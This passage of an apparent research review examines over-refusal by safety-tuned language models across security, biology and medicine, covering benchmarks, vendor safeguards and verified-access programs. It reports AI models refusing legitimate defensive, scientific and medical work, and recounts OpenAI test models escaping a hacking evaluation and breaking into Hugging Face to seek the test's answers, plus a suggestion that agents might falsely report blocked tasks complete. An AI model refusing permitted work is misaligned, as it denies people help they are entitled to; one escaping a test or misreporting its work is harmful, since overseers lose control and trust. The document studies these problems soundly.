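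| Training | Refused, chat | Refused, math | Refused, database queries | Refused, OR-Bench hard | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of math problems and database queries, where words such as "drop" and "inject" have ordinary technical meanings. They reduced safety a little compared with Alpaca. Safety fell more under reinforcement learning, where the share of harmful prompts not refused rose from 8% to 25%.

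The Alpaca results look suspiciously bad, though. That model refused 96% of grade-school math problems, while Lu and colleagues used almost as many Alpaca examples with 1,000 refusals and their Llama 3 model refused only about a fifth of XSTest prompts. The Alpaca model is therefore a weak baseline. Xue and colleagues provide better evidence that matching matters. When they made the harmless examples less like the triggers, refusals of chat prompts rose from 21% to 60%, while the share of harmful prompts not refused fell from 8% to 4%.

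Lu and colleagues instead train the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart before it learns to refuse. Their contrastive refinement uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. It pulls the internal representations of prompts of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart, with the strongest push for pairs that the model confuses most. Standard safety tuning follows. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

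| Training | Refused, OR-Bench hard | Refused, OKTest | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning | 41% | 11% | 93% | 45% |
| With XSTest prompts added | 41% | 13% | 91% | 45% |
| After contrastive refinement | 15% | 8% | 91% | 39% |

(OKTest is another set of harmless prompts with alarming words.)

The method greatly reduced over-refusal and barely reduced safety, but the model scored six points lower on the science questions. This is a poor trade for a scientist, who would get fewer refusals but less accurate answers. Both Qwen models in the study lost only three points each.

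Chen and colleagues retested contrastive refinement on three chat models. It beat plain supervised fine-tuning on some over-refusal tests and did worse on others. The comparison may be unfair, because Lu and colleagues designed the method for models that had not yet been safety-tuned.

Their own method, GOAL, also separates the two kinds of prompt. When it trains on harmless examples that sound harmful, it removes any part of the update that lies along the main directions of the refusal updates. It doesn't change the updates on harmful examples, so the model still learns to refuse those. On OKTest, which was not in the training data, GOAL cut Llama 2 7B's refusals from 24% to 3%, with little change in safety or general knowledge. Most of that reduction came from the data, since plain SFT on the same 500 examples, including 100 of these harmless ones, cut refusals to 8%.

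A simpler change is to rewrite the refusals in the safety data. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) removed stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" and kept only the explanation of why the request was harmful. After SFT on this data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 39% when the data included the stock phrases. Removing the phrases left compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one test but raised it from 2% to 6% on another. When the explanations named the specific harmful act, the model answered 80% of the harmless questions. Explanations are harder to misapply than a stock apology, which can follow any alarming word. For example, an explanation of why counterfeiting money is illegal has little to do with a question about printing a photograph.

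## Does safety tuning hinder legitimate security work?

Safety tuning does hinder legitimate security work, but there is no good public estimate of how often this happens with current models. Defenders take malware apart, trace how intruders got in and check whether attackers could exploit a flaw, so their requests often look like an attacker's. In one test, three models from 2024 refused about one in eight requests from a defense exercise. Newer models still refuse some of this work. Trained refusals and external safeguards both contribute to the problem.

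### Refusals in a student competition

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, was an early attempt to measure the problem. It reported a false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, but its prompts were synthetic. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers.

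Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 291 requests (12.2%). A program identified refusals by searching the answers for phrases typical of refusals, and keyword searches sorted the prompts into groups.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| With an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
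| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorization, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| About system hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Attack-related words matter less than the first two rows suggest. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained one, and that fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals were responses to those prompts. This helps explain why a classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or signs of authorization could hardly predict refusals. Its AUC was 0.57, meaning that it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used embeddings, which represent a prompt's meaning as numbers, had an AUC of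 0.83.

The models were therefore reacting to more than specific words. This fits the evidence that refusals spread from the prompts used in training to others that a model represents similarly. But embeddings capture many features of a prompt, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which ones led to refusals.

The finding about authorization is more surprising, but it also rests on only about 130 prompts. Prompts with both an attack word and a sign of authorization had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but there seem to have been only about ten of them. The keyword search also counted terms such as "our network" and "competition" as signs of authorization, though they are hardly claims of it. People may also be more likely to mention authorization when they ask for something risky.

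To deal with that last problem, the team had a model rewrite the prompts without the signs of authorization. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same, but the drop amounts to roughly ten refusals. The paper reports no second run of the original wording, so some of the drop could be ordinary variation between answers. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust claims of authorization because attackers often make them falsely. A model can't check such a claim, so it would be reasonable to ignore it, but treating it as a sign of bad intent is harder to defend.

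The program used to detect refusals may have inflated some of the rates, because it counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. A helpful analysis of a suspicious file might well include either phrase, so the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis probably includes some good answers.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. Given how often the two agreed, about 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and it missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds. However, the program flagged only 12% of the full dataset, far less than in the sample. If the same error rates applied there, false alarms and missed refusals would roughly cancel out, leaving the overall rate near 12%.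 Many individual labels would still be wrong, so the overall rate is more trustworthy than the differences between groups.

The study did not test any model before alignment. Base models seldom refuse, so alignment training or a filter presumably caused most of the refusals, but the results can't show how useful the missing answers would have been. Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, which is an attack tool even if it was meant for practice. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result, so it is unclear whether refusals made any team's defense worse.

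### Trained refusals and filters in current models

No comparable count of refused defensive requests seems to exist for models released in 2026. The nearest figures come from OpenAI, which tested its models on more dangerous requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits into one attack. The test measured how often a model responded, not whether the response worked.

| Model | Requests completed |
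|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, because the model itself refused 98% of the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol with further training on security tasks and fewer refusals. That training raised the completion rate to 95%.

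The filters may still matter for everyday defense. Removing a filter changes nothing if the model would refuse the request anyway, but the filter may be the only obstacle to a milder request that the model would answer. OpenAI says its filters block some legitimate defensive work, but it has not published how often this happens.

GPT-5.6 Sol refuses some security work that it has the skill to do. Without its filters, Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version that refuses less, on ExploitBench. In this benchmark, an agent has 300 turns to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on that test because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

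A model may also lack a skill because its developer chose not to teach it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately left security-focused training out of Claude Opus 5. The model found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of cases, close to the 80% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Lifting a filter or reducing refusals might not close that gap, because Opus 5 may never have learned to write such exploits.

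Anthropic's external safeguards can also respond to text that the user didn't write. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. When they flag a request as possible offensive security work, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. A defender's harmless question about a file can therefore set off a safeguard because of what an attacker put in the file.

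### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, ran into safeguards during a real attack in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

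Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the attacker's data, or the credentials it mentioned, left Hugging Face's systems.

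The first disclosure did not name the models that had failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to a later account, they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and had refused a large part of the work. That suggests they did some of it.

Either an external safeguard or a trained refusal could have stopped Claude. In its first account, Hugging Face blamed the providers' guardrails, and a log full of attack commands might trigger Anthropic's classifiers. Hugging Face avoided any provider's filter by running GLM-5.2 itself. The model still had any refusals it had learned in training, but these evidently didn't prevent the analysis. Because GLM-5.2 is a different model, its success doesn't show which safeguard stopped Claude.

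Hugging Face complained that safeguards held up its investigation while no usage policy restrained the attacker. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and run the test without its usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do. The imbalance was therefore real, but it came from a leading developer's safety test, not from criminals using an unrestricted model.

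The effect of the blocked requests on Hugging Face is hard to estimate because the disclosure doesn't include how much time the company lost, and the eventual analysis was fast. Hugging Face also has an interest in how people interpret the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that the company's business is built around open models and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restricting them. Delangue argued that defenders in the middle of an attack need tools that don't refuse to examine malicious code.

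The company wrote that the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that teams planning to rely on a commercial model should test it on real attack material in advance.

Such failures may be more serious when agents do the work. Campbell and colleagues argue that a person can try again or finish the job by hand, while an agent might skip a blocked step and report the task as complete. They did not test agents, and the people at Hugging Face noticed that their requests had failed.

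### Why developers restrict security requests

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. A defender who wants to repair the flaws and an attacker who wants to exploit them could word this request the same way. OpenAI therefore trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and uses classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. It admits that restrictions like these have made good-faith work harder.

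Anthropic says it does not try to block all security work on Claude Fable 5. It trains its classifiers to sort requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. But it chose to be cautious, and CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests.

Developers also have a commercial reason for caution. According to Forlini, the US government used export controls in June 2026 to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could bypass Fable's security safeguards. A company that fears losing a whole product may accept safeguards that frustrate some defenders.

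Critics reply that the restrictions mostly affect legitimate users. PiunikaWeb (2026) cites Tim Becker's argument that serious attackers run their own models and would not waste a secret vulnerability by describing it to Anthropic's public service. This is plausible for the most careful attackers, but others have used hosted models. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the GTG-1002 attack, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as evidence that failures in refusal policies can lead to real harm.

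That paper proposes a more careful way to decide what to refuse. Developers would weigh how much a request contributes to an attack and how risky it is against its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. They would also consider the task's technical complexity. This could reduce refusals caused by alarming words. Identical requests from different people would still be treated the same way, so developers have also begun to check who is asking.

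### Access for verified defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both reduce their safeguards for people who can show they do legitimate security work. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. By April, it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The program now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's program went from one level of access to three in October, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

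| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
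| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on the organization's own systems, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids | None |

Applicants give up some privacy and convenience. Anthropic requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organizations must provide registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks. The US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access. Anthropic also keeps users' data by default so that it can look for misuse. Logs may contain working credentials during an attack, so some defenders might still prefer a model on their own machines.

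Some legitimate defenders will not qualify for these programs. Anthropic says it may turn down an organization if it can't confirm what the organization does or sees a risk that someone could divert the access or compel the organization to share it. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Neither program automatically covers work for clients, which is most of what a security consultancy does. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, and OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing services to a partner program.

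Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. At OpenAI, the benefit of approval depends on the model. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Reducing refusals on those two requires Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for, so an independent researcher can pass OpenAI's checks and still face the standard safeguards on its latest general models.

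A dishonest user could still pass these checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse and uses them alongside its other safeguards.

There is little independent evidence of how much the programs help. OpenAI quotes an executive at the security firm SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. But OpenAI chose which customer to quote, so the account is not impartial, and the new model differs from the earlier ones in skill as well as in what it refuses.

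Users' complaints suggest that it has been hard to predict which requests will be blocked. PiunikaWeb reported in April that a block in Claude Code could force researchers to restart a whole session. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a request for Claude Code to explain part of a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that targeted Claude Code itself. The tool blocked the request and referred the user to the verification program. That block was probably deliberate, since Anthropic lists malware analysis among the tasks its classifiers may interrupt for unverified users.

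One reported problem with Fable looks more like a mistake. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, security expert Matt Suiche says that asking for secure code was enough to make the system treat the request as security work and switch to a weaker model. Under Anthropic's current guidance, everyday secure development needs no special access. If Suiche's experience was common, the safeguard was discouraging programmers from asking for code with fewer vulnerabilities. Suiche spoke in June, before Anthropic introduced the current tiers. Neither company's program pages report how often permitted requests are still blocked.

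## What does safety training cost in biology and chemistry?

The loss that researchers have measured in biology and chemistry is that models withhold skills they have. Most models answer nearly every harmless biology question, but the most heavily safeguarded ones refuse many of these questions or pass them to a weaker model. Much of this withholding comes from external safeguards rather than training. There is hardly any evidence on whether safety training also makes models worse at the scientific tasks they do attempt.

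### Why these sciences are hard to divide

Dual-use research can help or harm, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work that isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Diagnosis and surveillance can also be dual-use. A laboratory that wants to know which viruses are circulating in bats has to isolate them from samples, and so does someone who wants a dangerous virus for an attack. As in security work, both could ask a model the same question.

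In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tried to use three tiers instead of a single cutoff between safe and dangerous. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts.

| Tier | Prompts | Example of a topic | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading the checks on DNA orders | Only vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Isolating viruses from the environment | Verified scientists |
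| Related Biology | 144 | Telling vaccine antibodies from those left by an infection | Everyone |

The team gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. Three of those models also graded the replies by voting on whether each contained what the user had asked for. A useful answer with warnings still counted as an answer. General information offered instead counted as a refusal, as did a block by the developer's filter.

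### How often models refuse harmless biology

Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Most of the exceptions were Anthropic models. In the table, "risky" covers the upper two tiers, and the figures come from each model's first test, in April or May 2026.

| Model | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
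| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Every model that refused more than 90% of the risky prompts also refused at least 10% of the harmless ones. But all of them were Claude models, so the pattern may reflect one company's choices more than a general rule.

Marshall and colleagues argue that the strict models go wrong mainly on subjects near the boundary, such as virology and biosafety, rather than across biology as a whole. Their breakdown mostly supports this. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts near the boundary and 10 of the other 84, while Opus 4.7 refused 21 and 7. Still, the other 84 prompts cover subjects like cell biology and biochemistry, so Sonnet's refusal rate of about one in eight there is more than a marginal problem.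 Its refusals included three of the six prompts on protein engineering.

The strict models were also unevenly cautious. Sonnet refused five of the six harmless prompts about how pathogens evolve but answered half the prompts in one of the highest-risk themes, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

The harmless score probably understates how much help a working virologist loses. Many questions that come up in a virology lab belong to the middle tier, where BioTIER counts a refusal as correct because the model can't tell who is asking. A model with a perfect score would refuse all 149 questions in that tier.

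Stronger protection doesn't have to increase over-refusal. When the team retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the risky prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while its score on the harmless prompts changed by at most about two points. Nearly all of the July refusals came from a filter in Google's service, whereas none had in May. I find this the most encouraging result in the paper, though BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its risky ones, which makes them easier for a filter to let through.

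### Matched pairs in FORTRESS

A benchmark can make sorting by subject harder if it pairs each dangerous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) published 500 harmful prompts written by experts, covering chemical, biological and other weapons as well as terrorism and crime. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, says the full set has over 1,010. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a Korean adaptation, describes the harmless prompt as one that shares keywords or topics with the harmful one but has a clearly innocent purpose. As with XSTest, a model can't do well on both halves by answering everything.

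A language model grades each reply to a harmful prompt against a list of yes-or-no questions about what the reply gives away. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives recent scores for Palmyra x6, a model built to use tools. With its standard system message, the model scored 67.0 out of 100 for safety on the harmful prompts, compared with 58.4 without the message. With the message, it scored 96.4 for helpfulness on the paired harmless prompts. The model's larger problem was that it answered harmful prompts. But the scores combine all the topics, so good results on financial crime could hide weak ones on biology.

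The pairs also leave out the hardest cases. The harmful prompts use tricks such as role-play and emotional appeals, and the harmless prompts are obviously innocent. A real request for help with a virus experiment often uses no such tricks but isn't obviously innocent either.

### Refusals caused by retrieved documents

Scientists often have a model search the literature before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, so the model reads text that the user did not write. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGRefuse, a benchmark that tests whether harmful text among the retrieved documents leads a model to refuse a harmless question. One example asks for the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain. Two of the retrieved passages are relevant, and the third is about a fake medical certificate for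 euthanasia.

The benchmark has 2,970 combinations of a question with three, five or seven passages, in six fields including medicine and chemistry. On the test set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused chemistry questions most often, followed by medical and legal ones. Harmless passages caused few refusals, but placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled Llama's refusal rate.

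Some of these refusals may have been sensible. The prompt restricted the model to the passages supplied, and in some combinations every passage was harmful. In those cases, a model would have been right to reply that it could not answer the question from the passages, but the grading instructions seem to count such a reply as an indirect refusal.

Maskey and colleagues then reduced the refusals without retraining either model. They averaged the internal states recorded when the model answered harmless questions, did the same for harmless questions it refused, and took the difference:

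v = average(answered) − average(refused)

While the model writes, the method adds a multiple of v to its internal state h at one layer:

new h = h + αv

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1), and with α at 0.5 the method would shift every state by (1, −0.5). Llama's refusals fell to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. A change this simple can't have taught Llama any chemistry, so the model could evidently already attempt most of the questions it had been refusing. The judge accepted any attempt, however inaccurate, so the refusal rates don't show how well the model answered. The team also chose the layer and α using prompts from the test set, which probably makes the result look better than it is, and reported no figures for harmful questions after the change.

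### A question about soap

A small test from September 2026 shows what a refusal can look like to a specialist. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models to research a technique from clinical metagenomics, in which laboratories sequence all the DNA in a patient's sample to find the cause of an infection. Human DNA interferes with this, so some laboratories break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance, and destroy the DNA that spills out. The question was how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best with a lot of salt.

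Claude Opus 5.5 refused the request on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, wrote a report, which the molecular biologist Quick graded at 75%. Four open-weight models also answered, with grades from 60% to 85% depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

This result comes from one question and one grader. The researchers call it a single example and say that Claude's safeguards are erratic, with different results from the same model in the same week, so Opus 5.5 might have answered on another day. They quote a notice from an Opus 5.5 session that cites the model's "safeguards" as the cause, which suggests an external classifier. It is very unlikely that Opus 5.5 lost Opus 5's knowledge about soap, but the test can't confirm this because Opus 5.5 wrote nothing.

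### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took a much broader approach with Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers everyone who used Fable, so it is a poor guide to how often it happened to biologists. If 3% of all sessions concerned biology, the classifiers could reroute every one of them and stay well under 5%. This is close to what Anthropic described in the same announcement, which said that Fable would hand over most requests about biology and chemistry because the company preferred releasing it early with overly broad safeguards to releasing it later.

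*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable on about 8% of the tasks in the general index run by Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company. Most of these tasks were science questions. Vals AI, another outside tester, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its own tests. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and has since opened a verification program with looser safeguards for approved life scientists.

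The model behind Claude Fable 5 is skilled at biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic reports that in a blind comparison its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. This roughly measures what a biologist loses when Opus answers in Fable's place, but the result comes from the developer and covers only one kind of task.

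### The scientists Anthropic was worried about

Anthropic bases its case for such broad safeguards partly on how it has seen people use Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, but all of them had got around its ban on use from certain countries.

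In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work would have taken place at a military research institute. In the second, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says gave only limited help. BioTIER's results fit that account, as those two models refused only 28% and 41% of its risky prompts.

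The other three projects met little resistance. Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals. The classifiers were built to keep novices from making known weapons and did not cover new compounds that could become a painkiller or a poison.

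Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm when users' intent is hidden, and that the strongest biological abilities can be offered safely only through programs for trusted users. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), Weber, an outside expert and former US assistant secretary of defense, similarly called for limiting tools this capable to trusted researchers.

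The cases show that a request may not reveal its purpose, but they are less convincing as an argument for blocking whole fields. The chikungunya work continued after the block, and the platform its researchers used began sending sensitive prompts to more permissive models. Such models are easy to find. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky prompts. Anthropic's best reply is that a weaker model gives weaker help, and the bird flu case supports this. But outsiders can't check the details, because Anthropic chose the cases and withheld the institutions' names. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

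### Has any model lost scientific skill?

None of these studies shows that safety training has made models less capable in biology or chemistry. BioTIER records whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right, and Marshall and colleagues list answer quality as something still to be measured. Neither FORTRESS nor RAGRefuse compares scientific accuracy before and after safety training. Fable clearly still has the ability it appears to lack, because the same weights perform the tasks when Anthropic lifts the safeguards.

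The closest thing to evidence of lost skill is a result from Lu and colleagues, whose method for reducing over-refusal lowered Llama 3 8B's score on science questions by six points. But they compared two kinds of safety training on a small model, and the questions were not specifically about biology or chemistry.

Some developers may remove knowledge on purpose. Marshall and colleagues recommend leaving the most dangerous material out of pretraining data and note that researchers have used WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, as a target for unlearning, which trains a model to forget. Lifting a filter for a verified scientist would not restore that knowledge. To find out whether the removal also erases useful biology, researchers would have to compare the same model's answers with and without it, on questions that neither version refuses.

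## Does alignment make medical answers too cautious or less accurate?

Safety tuning can make a model much too cautious with medical questions, but there is no good evidence that it makes the answers less accurate. This is partly because few researchers have looked. Most tests in this field record whether a model answers but not whether the answer is medically correct.

### Four ways to fail a patient

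Suppose an adult with a toothache asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. For most adults it is, at the doses on the packets, though people with a stomach ulcer should avoid ibuprofen. A good answer says both things. A bad one can go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't give medical advice." |
| Hedging without need | A long list of rare interactions, with no word on whether the combination is usually safe |
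| Escalating everything | "Ask your doctor before you take either." |
| Being wrong | "No, the two drugs are too similar to combine." |

In the first three faults, the model withholds help it could probably give. The fourth is lost skill only if the model would have answered correctly before alignment. The faults overlap, since a refusal often ends by telling the user to see a doctor. The warning about ulcers is itself a caveat, so a test that simply counts caveats will give lower scores to some of the best answers.

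### Safe questions that look dangerous

Two benchmarks test medical over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The first, *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), used four language models to write questions about eight principles of medical ethics, such as privacy, at four levels of harm. One harmless question asks how hospitals should share out intensive-care beds fairly in a crisis. Models then rewrote every question, including the harmless ones, in three ways that people use to get harmful requests past safeguards: vague wording, role-play, and a code in which, for example, "homework" stands for "diagnosis". The final set has about 18,000 prompts.

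GPT-4o-mini sorts each answer into "accept", "caution" or "refuse". On a harmless prompt, only "accept" earns a point, so a careful answer scores no better than a refusal. The "caution" category is also broad. The paper's example is a reply that explains the benefits of childhood vaccines and addresses parents' concerns, which many doctors would be happy with.

Models did worst on the harmless prompts and the most harmful ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that rewriting the prompts makes harmful requests look safer and safe ones look more suspicious. If so, *CARES* measures how models treat oddly worded questions, and patients who ask plainly should get fewer refusals.

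For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,306 harmful health prompts and had the model Kimi K2 turn them into nearly 40,000 similar prompts meant to be harmless. They kept the 31,920 that at least four of seven safety classifiers rated harmless, so up to three classifiers could have flagged a "safe" prompt. The human check that the paper describes covered the topics of the harmful originals, not the safety of the new versions.

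The table shows how often some of the 30 models refused prompts in the benchmark's Hard set of 1,000.

| Model | All seven topics | Biological and chemical harm | Unqualified medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 86.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.5% | 52.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 60.8% | 25.6% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 20.7% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.4% | 22.7% |
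| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The way the team built the set guarantees high refusal rates like these. A prompt counts as hard if at least 10 of the same 30 models refused it, so the average refusal rate can't be below 33%, and it is 42%. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't reliably show how often models refuse patients.

The models in the comparison refused different kinds of prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused prompts that touched on poisons and pathogens, while Mistral Medium 3.1 mostly refused prompts that resembled requests for medical advice, which are presumably closer to what patients ask. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models refuse more, but their results are mixed. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-5 mini, and Llama 3.3 70B refused less than Llama 3.1 8B.

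The benchmark also scores "safe completion", in which a model acknowledges the risks and still gives substantive, accurate information. Cui and colleagues had called for finer distinctions like this after building OR-Bench, because a model has more options than refusing or complying in full.

Refusals were less common in a test that did not select for difficult prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Unlike in OR-Bench, models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation −0.10).

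### Five rounds of safety tuning

All of these tests compare finished models, so they can't show what alignment changed. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) come closest to a before-and-after test. They put each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through up to five rounds of preference tuning on *CARES* prompts. One of the four, Meditron, is Llama 3.1 8B further trained on medical text.

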